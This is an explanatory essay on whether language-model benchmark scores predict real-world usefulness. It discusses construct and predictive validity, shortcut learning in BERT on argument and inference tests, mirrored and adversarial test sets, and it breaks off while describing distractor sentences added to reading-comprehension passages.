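# Do benchmark scores of language models predict real-world usefulness? Shortcuts, adversarial tests and fitness for professional work

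## What is a benchmark, and what would count as predicting usefulness?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure and compare language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. These programs learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply to a request. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers read them. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on such tests. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists procurement among the decisions that good evaluation can inform and acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective an evaluator may have.

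*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarking to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had paid for grand promises about machine translation and vision, with little result. In the late 1980s the agency turned to narrow, concrete problems, made the data public, and judged each system on examples the system had not seen. This let outsiders check whether anything had improved. Whether such improvements carry over to useful work depends on what the score measures.

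### Items, graders and scores

An item is one question or task. Here is an invented one, in the style of a school science quiz:

> A metal spoon and a wooden spoon stand in the same pot of hot soup. Which handle becomes hot first?
> (A) the wooden one (B) the metal one (C) both at the same moment (D) neither

The benchmark's makers store a reference answer, here B. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the model's reply counts as correct. The score is usually the share of items the model got right.

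A benchmark's items are meant to test some ability that its makers care about. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon". In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. Exact matching takes little effort, which helps to explain its popularity. In the paper's review of 445 benchmarks, 81.3% used it for at least part of the scoring, while 13.0% used human ratings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that the decision to automate can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score and away from what they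 wanted to know.

A raw percentage means little without the chance level, the score that random guessing would earn. Chance is 25% with four options and 50% with two, so a score of 60% covers 47% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score on a four-option test, but only 20% on a two-option test. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced ARC, a collection of 7,787 school science questions. Its Challenge Set contains only questions that two simple programs both answered wrongly, one that looked up relevant text and one that relied on which words tend to occur together. The leading models of the day did not significantly beat random guessing on that set.

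### Training on the benchmark, or only being prompted

Many benchmarks are divided into separate sets of items. The ARC Challenge Set, for example, has 1,119 training items, 299 validation items (for choosing settings) and 1,172 test items, according to *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026). Until about 2020, researchers normally adjusted a model on a benchmark's training items and reported its results on the test items. Today they usually test a general model, which its developer has trained on many kinds of text. The tester only prompts the model, that is, gives it written instructions and perhaps a few solved examples.

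Under the older arrangement, a score estimated how often the model would be right on further items from the same source. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this estimate requires that the test items be independent of the model, that they be drawn independently from the same population, and that there be enough of them. If a model would get 80% of all such items right, its score on a test of 1,172 items will fall within about 2.3 points of that figure 95 times in 100. With 31 items, the margin is about 14 points. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

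"From the same source" is a major restriction, though. If the people who wrote the items had habits, a model could learn those habits from the training items and use them to answer the test items, which is one way shortcuts arise. A general model not fine-tuned on the training items has less opportunity to do this, but its training text may contain the test items themselves. The independence condition then fails, and the tester may have no way to find out.

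### Three claims from one score

People use benchmark scores to support three different claims. The first is that a model has an ability, such as mathematical reasoning. The second is that it is better than another model. The third is that it is fit for a job, meaning useful enough and safe enough for a specific task in a specific setting.

None of these conclusions follows from the score alone. Freiesleben and Zezulka express this as a formula in which a measurement and a set of assumptions together imply a conclusion, and different conclusions need different assumptions. To conclude that a model has an ability, one has to assume that the test items cover that ability and can't be answered correctly without it. Comparing two models requires weaker assumptions. Even if half the items are too easy, the better model may still score higher, provided that the flaw helps both about equally. Judging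 fitness for a job requires facts that the test items don't contain: how long people take to check the output, how much harm an undetected error does, and how well the work went before the model was used.

An invented example shows how much the last two claims can differ. An insurer wants a model to draft letters to customers. A clerk working alone takes 20 minutes to write a letter. With the model, the clerk spends 10 minutes checking each draft, sends it if it is sound, and otherwise writes the letter from scratch.

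| Model | Test score | Drafts fit to send | Average minutes per letter | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 30% | 24 | −4 |
| B | 81% | 40% | 22 | −2 |
| C | 90% | 55% | 19 | +1 |

The test ranks the models correctly, and an insurer that had to pick one should pick C. But A and B make the clerk slower, and C saves one minute in twenty. Nobody could have worked this out from the scores alone, because it also depends on how long the clerk takes to check a draft. If a clerk could check a draft in 4 minutes, all three models would save time (2, 4 and 7 minutes per letter) with the same test scores.

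### Rank correlation

Researchers express agreement between two orderings as a rank correlation, a number from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). In Spearman's version, when there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two orderings. In the table every d is zero, so ρ = 1 between test score and minutes saved. If B and C swapped places in the last column, the sum of the squared differences would be 2 and ρ would fall to 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Three models are far too few for a real study, since a random order would match perfectly one time in six.

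The measure ignores how high the scores are. For example, *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on second-language teaching, scored nine models on 1,000 tasks and then again on only the 267 tasks where the top three models had all scored below 80%. Scores dropped by roughly 12 to 15 points, but the order of the nine models did not change. A school that wanted to know how often a model's help would be good enough would have gotten rather different impressions from the two sets of scores.

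### Construct validity and predictive validity

The vocabulary for judging such claims comes from psychology, where testers have long had to assess qualities that they can't measure directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws on Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that a test needs construct validation whenever people interpret it as a measure of a quality that has no direct, agreed measure. Reasoning, unlike height, is such a quality.

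Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A spelling test has high construct validity as a measure of spelling but very little as a measure of literary talent. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that pupils sit without calculators. Its questions therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with, so the score would be misleading as a measure of general mathematical ability.

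Researchers can look for construct validity by comparing scores across tests. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also requires that these scores agree less closely with scores on tests of something else. Otherwise the "mathematics" benchmarks may only reflect that some models are better at everything.

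Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark articles they reviewed presented some evidence of construct validity, and they accepted fairly modest kinds, such as an argument that the design captures what users want. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes more harshly that the lack of validity evidence leaves many benchmarks largely useless. That is a fair warning against the claim that a benchmark measures ability, but it seems too strong as a general verdict, because a test may still rank models well even when there is poor evidence about what it measures.

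Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores forecast an outcome measured outside the test. An entrance exam has predictive validity if applicants with higher marks later do better in their courses. For AI systems, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses performance in real deployment as the outcome.

A test can have one kind of validity without the other. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading level because both increase with age, but it doesn't measure reading. Similarly, a benchmark score could predict a language model's usefulness only because both increase with the model's general quality. A study of predictive validity therefore has to show that the benchmark improves on predictions made from the model's size and its results on other tests.

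Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, show how to test whether benchmarks predict performance on other tasks. They scored 23 openly available models on four common-sense benchmarks and on eight further tasks that should need common sense, such as working out what a character in a story wrongly believes. They computed Spearman correlations between the two sets of scores, first plain and then with model size, model family and scores on unrelated tests held constant. They also fitted a prediction on five model families and tested it on the sixth. The benchmarks predicted scores on two of the eight tasks strongly and consistently, but predicted sarcasm scores poorly. The method is sound, but the eight tasks are themselves test sets, with between 31 and about 200 items each. Nobody in the study used the models to do a job, so even a perfect correlation would not have shown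 that the benchmarks predict usefulness.

That limitation is common. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting. The review covers work published up to 2024, and some newer benchmarks are closer to professional work. Even realistic items are not enough to establish usefulness, because they leave out the clerk's 10 minutes of checking. For that reason, the international network lists "human uplift" studies as a separate kind of evaluation, which its guidance on automated tests does not cover. These studies compare what people can do with and without an AI system.

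### Usefulness as a difference

Usefulness is the change in what people achieve because they used the model, after the costs of checking and of errors. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, give the idea a formal shape. They write

U = C(after) − C(before),

where C stands for a person's capability to reach a certain goal, in a certain setting, at a certain time. C is a list of measurements and not a single number: it might contain the quality of decisions, safety, and how much the person still remembers a month later. U is then a list too, and some of its entries can be negative. One can weight the entries and add them up in order to reach a decision, but Mondal and Bhardwaj regard that as a step in reporting, because a total can hide a loss in one entry behind a gain in another.

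The word "before" could refer to either of two baselines. Suppose that a student solves 5 problems out of 10 in September, without help. In December the student solves 8 with a model and 4 without it. Compared with unassisted work on the same day, the model adds 4 problems. Compared with September, the student's own ability has gone down by 1. Both figures are legitimate, and an employer may care about the first and a teacher about the second. But the drop of 1 may not reflect the model's effect, since the student might have reached 7 by December without using it. Only a comparison with similar students who did not use the model can show that. Mondal and Bhardwaj define utility as a counterfactual change, and they call for comparisons between people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

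They name three ways in which scores can fail to reflect usefulness. In "proxy displacement", an easily computed measure replaces the thing that matters. For instance, automatically written software documentation can score well on similarity to a reference text and still contain factual errors. "Temporal collapse" means treating performance at one moment as if it would last. Their cases include mental-health chatbots that reduced symptoms over two or three weeks, while reviews found only weak and mixed evidence of benefit at longer follow-up. "Distributional concealment" means reporting an average that hides the groups for whom the system works badly. In their hypothetical example, a coding assistant scores 89% on a benchmark but brings a gain of 0.4 for senior engineers, a loss of 0.3 for juniors and a loss of 0.5 for security review.

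Mondal and Bhardwaj partly accept the objection that these problems only call for better benchmarks. They could have accepted more of it, because a benchmark maker can add checks for factual errors or report results group by group. Temporal collapse is harder to fix this way, because a test that a model takes in one sitting involves no person whose skills could grow or fade.

Their position paper rests on 28 cases (25 or 24 in some parts of the text), which they selected because a good score had accompanied a poor result. Several don't involve language models, among them a formula for predicting healthcare costs, classifiers for chest X-rays, a score for screening tenants and the COMPAS tool for estimating the risk of reoffending. Others have thin support. For AI-written summaries, they cite memory research from 2006 and 2011 and infer from it that such summaries plausibly weaken learning.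 In the introduction, they report that a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis missed 67% of cases, but in the table of cases they rate its performance in the same outside validation as high or reasonable. The collection suits a position paper because it illustrates the gap, but it cannot measure how common the gap is. That would require a sample of deployments chosen before anyone knew how they turned out.

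## How did a model nearly match people on an argument test by using word cues?

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is a clear example of a model learning the item writers' habits. On a test of whether a reader can follow an argument, its best score was three points below the human average. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, traced the score to cues in the wording, above all the word "not", and built a version of the test on which BERT did no better than chance.

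### Claims, reasons and warrants

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) bases the test on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of arguments, in which a warrant is the assumption that connects a reason to a claim. Someone who tells you to take an umbrella because it is raining relies on the warrant that it is bad to get wet. People seldom state such assumptions, because they expect others to share them.

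Each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, and the model has to pick the warrant that supports the claim. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right warrant is "Other search engines do not redirect to Google". The wrong one, which the researchers call the alternative warrant, is "All other search engines redirect to Google". If that were true, people who avoided Google would end up there anyway, and the same reason would support the opposite claim.

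Habernal and colleagues took the arguments from readers' comments on 188 debates in the *New York Times*. Online workers summarised the reasons, then wrote the alternative warrant, an assumption under which the reason would support the opposite claim. They wrote the other warrant last, changing the alternative as little as possible so that it supported the original claim.

Adding "not" is often the smallest change that reverses a sentence. Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020), in *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, attribute the cue to the workers' habit of making this change. The workers wrote the right warrant second, which would also explain why "not" appeared more often in it.

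Habernal and colleagues split the resulting 1,970 items by the year of the debate, with 1,210 for training, 316 for validation and 444 for testing. They also gave 173 people ten questions each, drawn from a sample of 100 test items. The average score was 79.8%, and people with extensive formal training in reasoning, logic or argumentation averaged 90.9%. The lower figure includes these trained people, although Niven and Kao label it "untrained".

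### BERT's 77%

Twenty-one systems competed on the test in 2018. The winner scored 71.2% and the runner-up 60.6%. Niven and Kao then fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on the 1,210 training items, 20 times from different random starting points. The best run reached 77.0% on the test items. The median was 71.2%, and the mean was 67.1% because five runs failed to train and stayed close to chance.

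The researchers were suspicious of BERT's near-human score. Solving the Google item by reasoning requires knowing that Google is a search engine and how redirection would limit consumers' choice, and the training items don't teach such things. When the researchers looked at the items that BERT got right in run after run, they found that it was relying on particular words in the warrants.

BERT could easily rely on word cues because it scored each warrant separately, based on that warrant together with the claim and the reason, and picked the one with the higher score. If it had learned in training to give warrants containing "not" a higher score, it would do so whatever the argument was about.

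### Measuring a cue

Niven and Kao define three quantities for a cue *k*, which is a word or a pair of adjacent words, in a set of *n* items:

- Applicability, α, is the number of items in which *k* appears in one warrant but not in the other.
- Productivity, π, is the share of those items in which the warrant with *k* is the right one: π = (applicable items where *k* points to the right answer) / α.
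- Coverage, ξ, is the share of all items to which the cue applies: ξ = α / n.

With two options, a cue helps if its productivity is above 0.5, and it helps more often the higher its coverage.

Over the whole dataset, "not" has a coverage of 0.64 and a productivity of 0.61. It therefore appears in just one of the two warrants in about 1,260 of the 1,970 items, and in about 770 of those it marks the right answer. It does so in the Google item. It fails in an item that defends marijuana by comparing it with milk, where the right warrant is "milk is similar to marijuana" and the wrong one is "milk is not marijuana". Suppose a program picks the warrant with "not" whenever it can and otherwise guesses. Its expected score is

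0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.57.

Overall, the rule would score 57% without using the claim or the reason. On the training items, coverage is 0.66 and productivity 0.65, so it would score about 60%. On the test items, coverage rises to 0.77 but productivity falls to 0.52. The rule would score between 51% and 52% there, so "not" by itself explains almost none of BERT's 77%.

Niven and Kao treat "not" as the strongest of many cues, which also included common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and pairs such as "will not". BERT depended less on "not" than two simpler models did, which suggests to them that it had learned when to ignore the word and use subtler combinations. That is plausible, but they counted only single words and pairs. The counts show that a shortcut would have helped a model on the training items, but Niven and Kao had to experiment on the model to find out how much of its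 score came from shortcuts.

### Hiding parts of each item

A partial-input test gives the model too little of an item to solve it properly. Niven and Kao trained and tested BERT on the warrants alone, then on the warrants with only the reason or only the claim.

| What BERT saw | Best run | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 77.0% | 71.2% | 67.1% |
| Warrants only | 71.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% |
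| Reason and warrants | 75.0% | 57.4% | 60.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2% | 50.3% | 53.2% |

The items in the second row have no claim, so there is no argument to complete. The best run still got 71% right, about the same as the winner of the 2018 contest got with the full items.

From the best runs, Niven and Kao calculate that the warrants account for 71 points, the reason adds 4 and the claim adds 2. Since these sum to 77, they conclude that cues account for BERT's entire performance. The sum is weak evidence because each number comes from the highest-scoring of a set of runs, and a score of 75% on 444 items has a margin of about 4 points either way, as large as the gain from adding the reason. The same calculation also fails on the average scores. Adding the reason to the warrants lowers the average by 5.6 points and adding the claim instead lowers it by 12.4, which would predict 47.6%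 for the full items, but the actual mean was 67.1%. Failed training runs probably pull some of these averages down, so they are a poor guide too, but nothing suggests that the contributions of the three parts can simply be added.

The BERT that saw only warrants was trained separately from the one that saw everything. Its score of 71% shows that a model can get that far without the argument, but the BERT that saw everything might have reached similar scores in another way.

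Niven and Kao had noticed a hint of the problem a year earlier in their own contest entry, described in *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018). When they removed the claim that the argument was meant to support, the model's accuracy fell only from 64.43% to 60.60%, so it kept almost three quarters of its margin over chance. They suspected that some reasons reveal the writer's attitude, so that a model could match a positive reason with a positive warrant.

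### The mirrored test set

The design of Habernal and colleagues' items allowed a better check. The alternative warrant, which is the wrong answer, supports the opposite claim when combined with the reason. Niven and Kao therefore made a second version of every item by negating the claim and keeping the reason and both warrants, so that the alternative warrant became the right answer.

| | Original item | Mirrored item |
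|---|---|---|
| Reason | People can choose not to use Google | Same |
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| "Other search engines do not redirect to Google" | Right | Wrong |
| "All other search engines redirect to Google" | Wrong | Right |

Most of the negated claims already existed elsewhere in the dataset, because each debate came with two opposing claims. A native English speaker negated the rest by hand. The new test set contains both versions of each item, 888 in all.

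Any model that ignores the claim must score exactly 50% on this set. To see why, let *s*(R, W) be the score that such a model gives to warrant W when the reason is R, and *s*(R, A) its score for the alternative A. The claim doesn't enter into either score. If *s*(R, W) is the higher one, the model picks W in the original item, which is right, and picks W again in the mirrored item, which is wrong. If *s*(R, A) is higher, it picks A both times and is wrong first and right second. Either way it gets one item right in every pair, and so 444 of 888. (A model that breaks ties at random gets 50% on average.)

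The proof applies to any cue in the warrants, including the word "not" and combinations of cues too subtle for anyone to have listed. It also applies to a model that matches a reason with a warrant that is similarly positive in tone, or that picks whichever warrant is more likely to be true. In each case, the model loses on the mirrored copies whatever accuracy it gained on the originals.

Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original items, including the cues, and used the mirrored set for validation and testing. This is according to the paper's text and notes, although the caption of the results table refers to a mirrored training set. The best run scored 53.3% and the mean was 50.4%. With the warrants alone, the mean was 50.1%, as expected from the proof.

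This is far stronger evidence than the sum, because it tests a BERT given the whole item. A reader who understood the arguments should have done about as well on the mirrored copies as on the originals. A run that still got 71% of the originals right could average 50% only by getting about 30% of the copies right, which means it mostly gave the same answer after the claim was reversed.

Rodrigues and colleagues at the University of Lisbon checked whether the problem was specific to BERT by reconstructing six of the 2018 systems and running them on both versions of the dataset.

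| System | Original test set | Mirrored test set |
|---|---|---|
| GIST (winner in 2018) | 71.4% | 50.0% |
| BLCU NLP | 64.2% | 46.6% |
| NLITrans (Niven and Kao) | 62.3% | 55.5% |
| ECNU | 58.3% | 49.8% |
| SNU IDS | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| TakeLab | 54.1% | 52.3% |

The winner lost its entire margin over chance. The flaw helped some systems more than others, so the original scores were also unreliable for comparing them. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.43, although most of the mirrored scores are so close to 50% that their order is largely noise.

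According to Rodrigues and colleagues, the organisers of the 2018 contest had already mentioned negation cues in the data and described a remedy, but did not apply it. In 2017, Habernal and colleagues had added mirrored items to their training set, but not to the test set, and found that their models then did no better than guessing. They suspected that the opposing claims were too similar in wording for the models to tell apart. In hindsight, the added items may have made the cues the models had relied on useless.

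### Had BERT learned nothing?

Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension." For the models they trained, this is close to right. The results suggest that the models made little or no use of the claim, and one can't judge whether a warrant supports a claim without using the claim. Habernal and colleagues had in mind an application that would sort good warrants from bad ones in new arguments. The 77% score would have badly misled anyone who hoped to use such a model for this, because new arguments would not reflect the editing habits of the people who wrote the test.

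The conclusion would go too far, however, if it were applied to what BERT could learn. The researchers trained it on 1,210 examples in which cues in the warrants often led to the right answer. Training reinforces whatever reduces errors, so once a model has found an easy way to do that, training does little to make it learn how redirects bear on monopoly. Results from this small, flawed training set can't show what BERT, or another model, would have learned from a large set without cues.

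It is also unclear how well people would do on the mirrored items, because the 173 participants answered only original ones. Later papers reuse their 90.9% as the human score for the mirrored set. Some mirrored arguments may be weaker, since Habernal and colleagues required only that the alternative warrant give some plausible support to the opposite claim. That could lower a careful reader's score somewhat, but not to 50%.

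### Later models on the mirrored set

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested models that had not been trained on the task. They joined each reason, warrant and claim into a sentence and took the version to which the model gave the higher probability as its answer. The larger BERT scored 47.7% on the original items and 51.7% on the mirrored ones. This supports Niven and Kao's diagnosis because it suggests that BERT had almost no relevant ability before training on the task, and that its 77% came from the training items. RoBERTa-large, which has the same design as BERT but was trained on far more text, scored 59.9% on the mirrored set.

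Some models scored much higher when researchers mirrored the training items as well. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned several models on 2,420 such items. Over five runs, RoBERTa-large averaged 81.5% on the mirrored test set and T5-Large 74.3%, but GPT2-Medium averaged only 54.0%. RoBERTa-large's score was above the human average of 79.8% but below the 90.9% of people with extensive training.

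Branco and colleagues repeated the partial-input test with a RoBERTa model that scored 83.1% on full items. Without the claim, the model scored exactly 50.0%, as the proof requires, but without the reason it still scored 78.5%. It had become sensitive to the claim but hardly needed the reason, which is supposed to be half of the argument.

Mirroring cancels only those cues that work without the claim, so a program could still use cues that link the claim to the warrant. In the original Google item, the claim and the right warrant both contain "not", while in the mirrored copy neither does. A program that matched negation with negation would get both versions right, and a test set made of such pairs would never expose it. Niven and Kao had found that BERT scored above chance when they trained it on mirrored items, and they attributed this to regularities that link claims with warrants. They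 avoided the problem by training on the original items, in which those regularities were different.

Branco and colleagues looked for remaining word cues and found none with a productivity above 0.5, so they suspected more complicated shortcuts. But their search could not have found such a cue on this dataset, because they counted only words in the warrants, and mirroring forces the productivity of every such word to 0.5. They would have missed a cue that combined the claim and the warrant. They could rule out memorisation as an explanation, because they found no overlap between the test items and the models' training text.

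The 78.5% may also partly reflect common sense, since people might not need the reason very often either. If the claim is that you should take an umbrella, and the choice is between "it is bad to get wet" and "it is good to get wet", you can answer without being told that it is raining. None of these studies had people take the test without the reasons, so one can't tell how much of the score reflects common sense about claims and warrants and how much reflects leftover cues. Either way, the test measures understanding of arguments less well than its design suggests.

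Two other results from Branco and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had some real ability, but less than its score implied. When they trained it on a different common-sense quiz and none of the argument training items, it scored 62.7% on the mirrored set. It could not have learned the argument writers' habits this way, and a model that ignored the claim would have scored 50%. They also searched for near-synonym swaps that would change the fully trained model's answers, and these swaps lowered its accuracy from 83.1% to 47.6%. Because the search looked for the worst case, the lower figure doesn't show how the model would do on ordinary rewording.

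Scores for current models on the mirrored set are hard to find. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and ten openly available models on 46 argumentation tasks, including the choice between two warrants. They cite the original dataset as the source for that task. They only prompt the models in their main set-up, so the biggest worry is that the training text contained the answers, which Habernal and colleagues had published years earlier.

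## Why do models learn shortcuts, and how common were they?

BERT's reliance on words in the warrants was a normal result of training. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model makes fewer errors on the training items. Relying on any feature that correlates with the right answer can reduce those errors, even if the test's makers didn't intend it. In the late 2010s, researchers found such unintended features in many of the best-known language benchmarks.

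### Why the easy rule wins

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when position no longer distinguished stars from moons. An ordinary test set could not have exposed this, because all three rules give the same answers on it.

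Which rule a model learns depends on what is easy for that model. A convolutional network responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in a picture, so it could not have used position. The usual measure of error also matters. For each item it is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. With two options, the correction that training makes is proportional to 1 − *p*. A model that is still guessing has *p* = 0.5. If a cue raises *p* to 0.99, the correction shrinks to a fiftieth, so training does little to push the model towards a harder rule that would give the same answers.

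Cues in language tests are seldom that reliable. Even "not" often pointed to the wrong warrant, so a model that relied on it would still make many errors, which training would keep correcting. But the model can reduce those errors just as well by learning a second cue as by learning to understand.

More data rarely helps, according to Geirhos and colleagues, because large datasets also contain systematic biases. They describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. It performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals. A shortcut like this does little harm to a model's usefulness as long as the cue also holds where people use the model, but they can't determine that from the test score.

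### Cues without careless writers

Cues can appear even in items that people didn't write. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used a program to generate logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts (Alice is smart, Alice is cautious) and some rules (anyone smart and cautious is sad), and asks whether a further statement about Alice follows.

The researchers first showed that BERT can solve these puzzles. They set its parameters by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one step of reasoning, and this version got every puzzle right. They then trained BERT in the normal way on puzzles from two generators. The "rules-first" generator drew facts and rules at random and worked out the answer. The "answers-first" generator decided which statements were true and then drew facts and rules to match. Either generator can produce every possible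 puzzle.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps of reasoning | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

The rules of logic don't depend on which program generates a puzzle, so a model that had learned to reason should have done equally well on both programs' puzzles. Training BERT on a mixture of the two didn't solve the problem. The model then scored 95.6% on six-step puzzles from the mixture, but 55.2% on those from a slightly altered version of the answers-first generator.

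One cue was the number of rules, because more rules give more ways to prove a statement. Among rules-first puzzles, the answer was "true" half the time with 38 rules and 92.7% of the time with 80. When the researchers balanced the training puzzles with up to 80 rules to remove this cue, BERT's score on six-step answers-first puzzles rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

Removing several cues together can require generating many more puzzles. For one combination of three features, 99.1% of the puzzles had the answer "true". Balancing that group without shrinking it requires half of its puzzles to have the answer "false". Since only 0.9% do, the generator has to produce 0.5 / 0.009 ≈ 56 times as many puzzles.

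Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. The results on long proofs fit that conclusion, but the BERT trained on rules-first puzzles still scored 96% or more on answers-first puzzles with up to three steps, so part of what it learned carried over. The conclusion is better supported for the BERT trained on answers-first puzzles, which scored only 66.9% on rules-first puzzles that needed a single step.

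### Answering from one sentence out of two

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. For two large collections of these sentence pairs, SNLI and MultiNLI, online workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true given the premise, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false.

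In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple program on the hypotheses alone, using only which words and pairs of adjacent words occurred in them. The program correctly classified 67.0% of SNLI's test items, and 53.9% and 52.3% of the items in MultiNLI's two test sets. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 35%.

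The workers' habits explain much of this. To write a false sentence quickly, they used words such as "nobody", or "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was also a sign of a false sentence, probably because many of the photos described in SNLI's premises showed dogs. For true sentences, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" and "outdoors". Both words were in the example in SNLI's instructions, where "There are animals outdoors" followed from a sentence about two dogs running through a field. For sentences that were possibly true, they often added a reason or a purpose, which made the sentences longer. None of the telltale words was very frequent, so the program must have combined many small cues.

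Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of check on ten collections. On six of them, a model that saw only the hypothesis clearly beat always giving the most common answer, and on the other four it had no advantage. On one of the six it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models that saw both sentences (80.6%). The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two collections in which workers had written hypotheses to order, but the model also succeeded on four collections built in other ways, which shows that other methods of construction leave cues too.

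### Judging by shared words

Some shortcuts use both the premise and the hypothesis, so a hypothesis-only test would miss them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were accepting any hypothesis whose words all appeared in the premise. This rule correctly accepts "The actor paid the judge" when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", but wrongly accepts it when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

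Training on MultiNLI favored the rule, which was right in 89% of the cases where it applied. Of the 392,702 training items, 2,158 supported it and 261 contradicted it. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model could handle those by learning negation as a second cue, without giving up the rule.

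The researchers built a test set called HANS from sentence templates. Its 30,000 items cover the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. One accepts any unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "the actor danced" in "The doctor near the actor danced". The other accepts any complete grammatical unit, such as "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran". In half the items the rule gives the right answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong one. BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test, did as follows:

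| Rule | Items where the rule is right | Items where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken stretch | 99% | 4% |
| Complete unit | 98% | 16% |

A model that was guessing would have scored around 50% in every cell, so scores far below that are good evidence that BERT was applying something close to these rules. Three other models showed the same pattern. The researchers excluded more than half of the online workers for failing simple control questions, and the rest averaged 76%. Three people trained in linguistics averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well on both kinds of item, so they were not using the rules.

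McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like items to the training data, and BERT's scores rose to about 100%. To test whether it had merely learned the templates, they repeated the training with some sentence types left out. BERT did well on some of the omitted types but failed completely on passives. When the only passives in the training data were ones whose hypothesis followed, it scored 0% on passives whose hypothesis did not follow, and it also scored 0% in the reverse case. It seems to have replaced the old rule with a new one about passives.

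The sentences on which the overlap rule fails are rare in MultiNLI, so the flaw barely affected the average score. How much the flaw would matter in practice depends on the job. A program that sorts news by topic can still do its job if it confuses who paid whom, but one that reads contracts can't.

### A false lead in the passage

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) found a similar weakness in systems that answer questions about a passage. They used SQuAD, a benchmark of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, in which every answer is a piece of text from the paragraph. Its F1 score measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the reference answer, with 100 for a perfect match.

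They added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. A program wrote it by changing some words of the question, making up an answer of the right type and combining the two into a statement, which online workers then corrected. For example, the answer to the question of which city Tesla moved to in 1880 is Prague, and a suitable sentence to add is "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." It shares many words with the question but is about someone else, so the right answer is still Prague.

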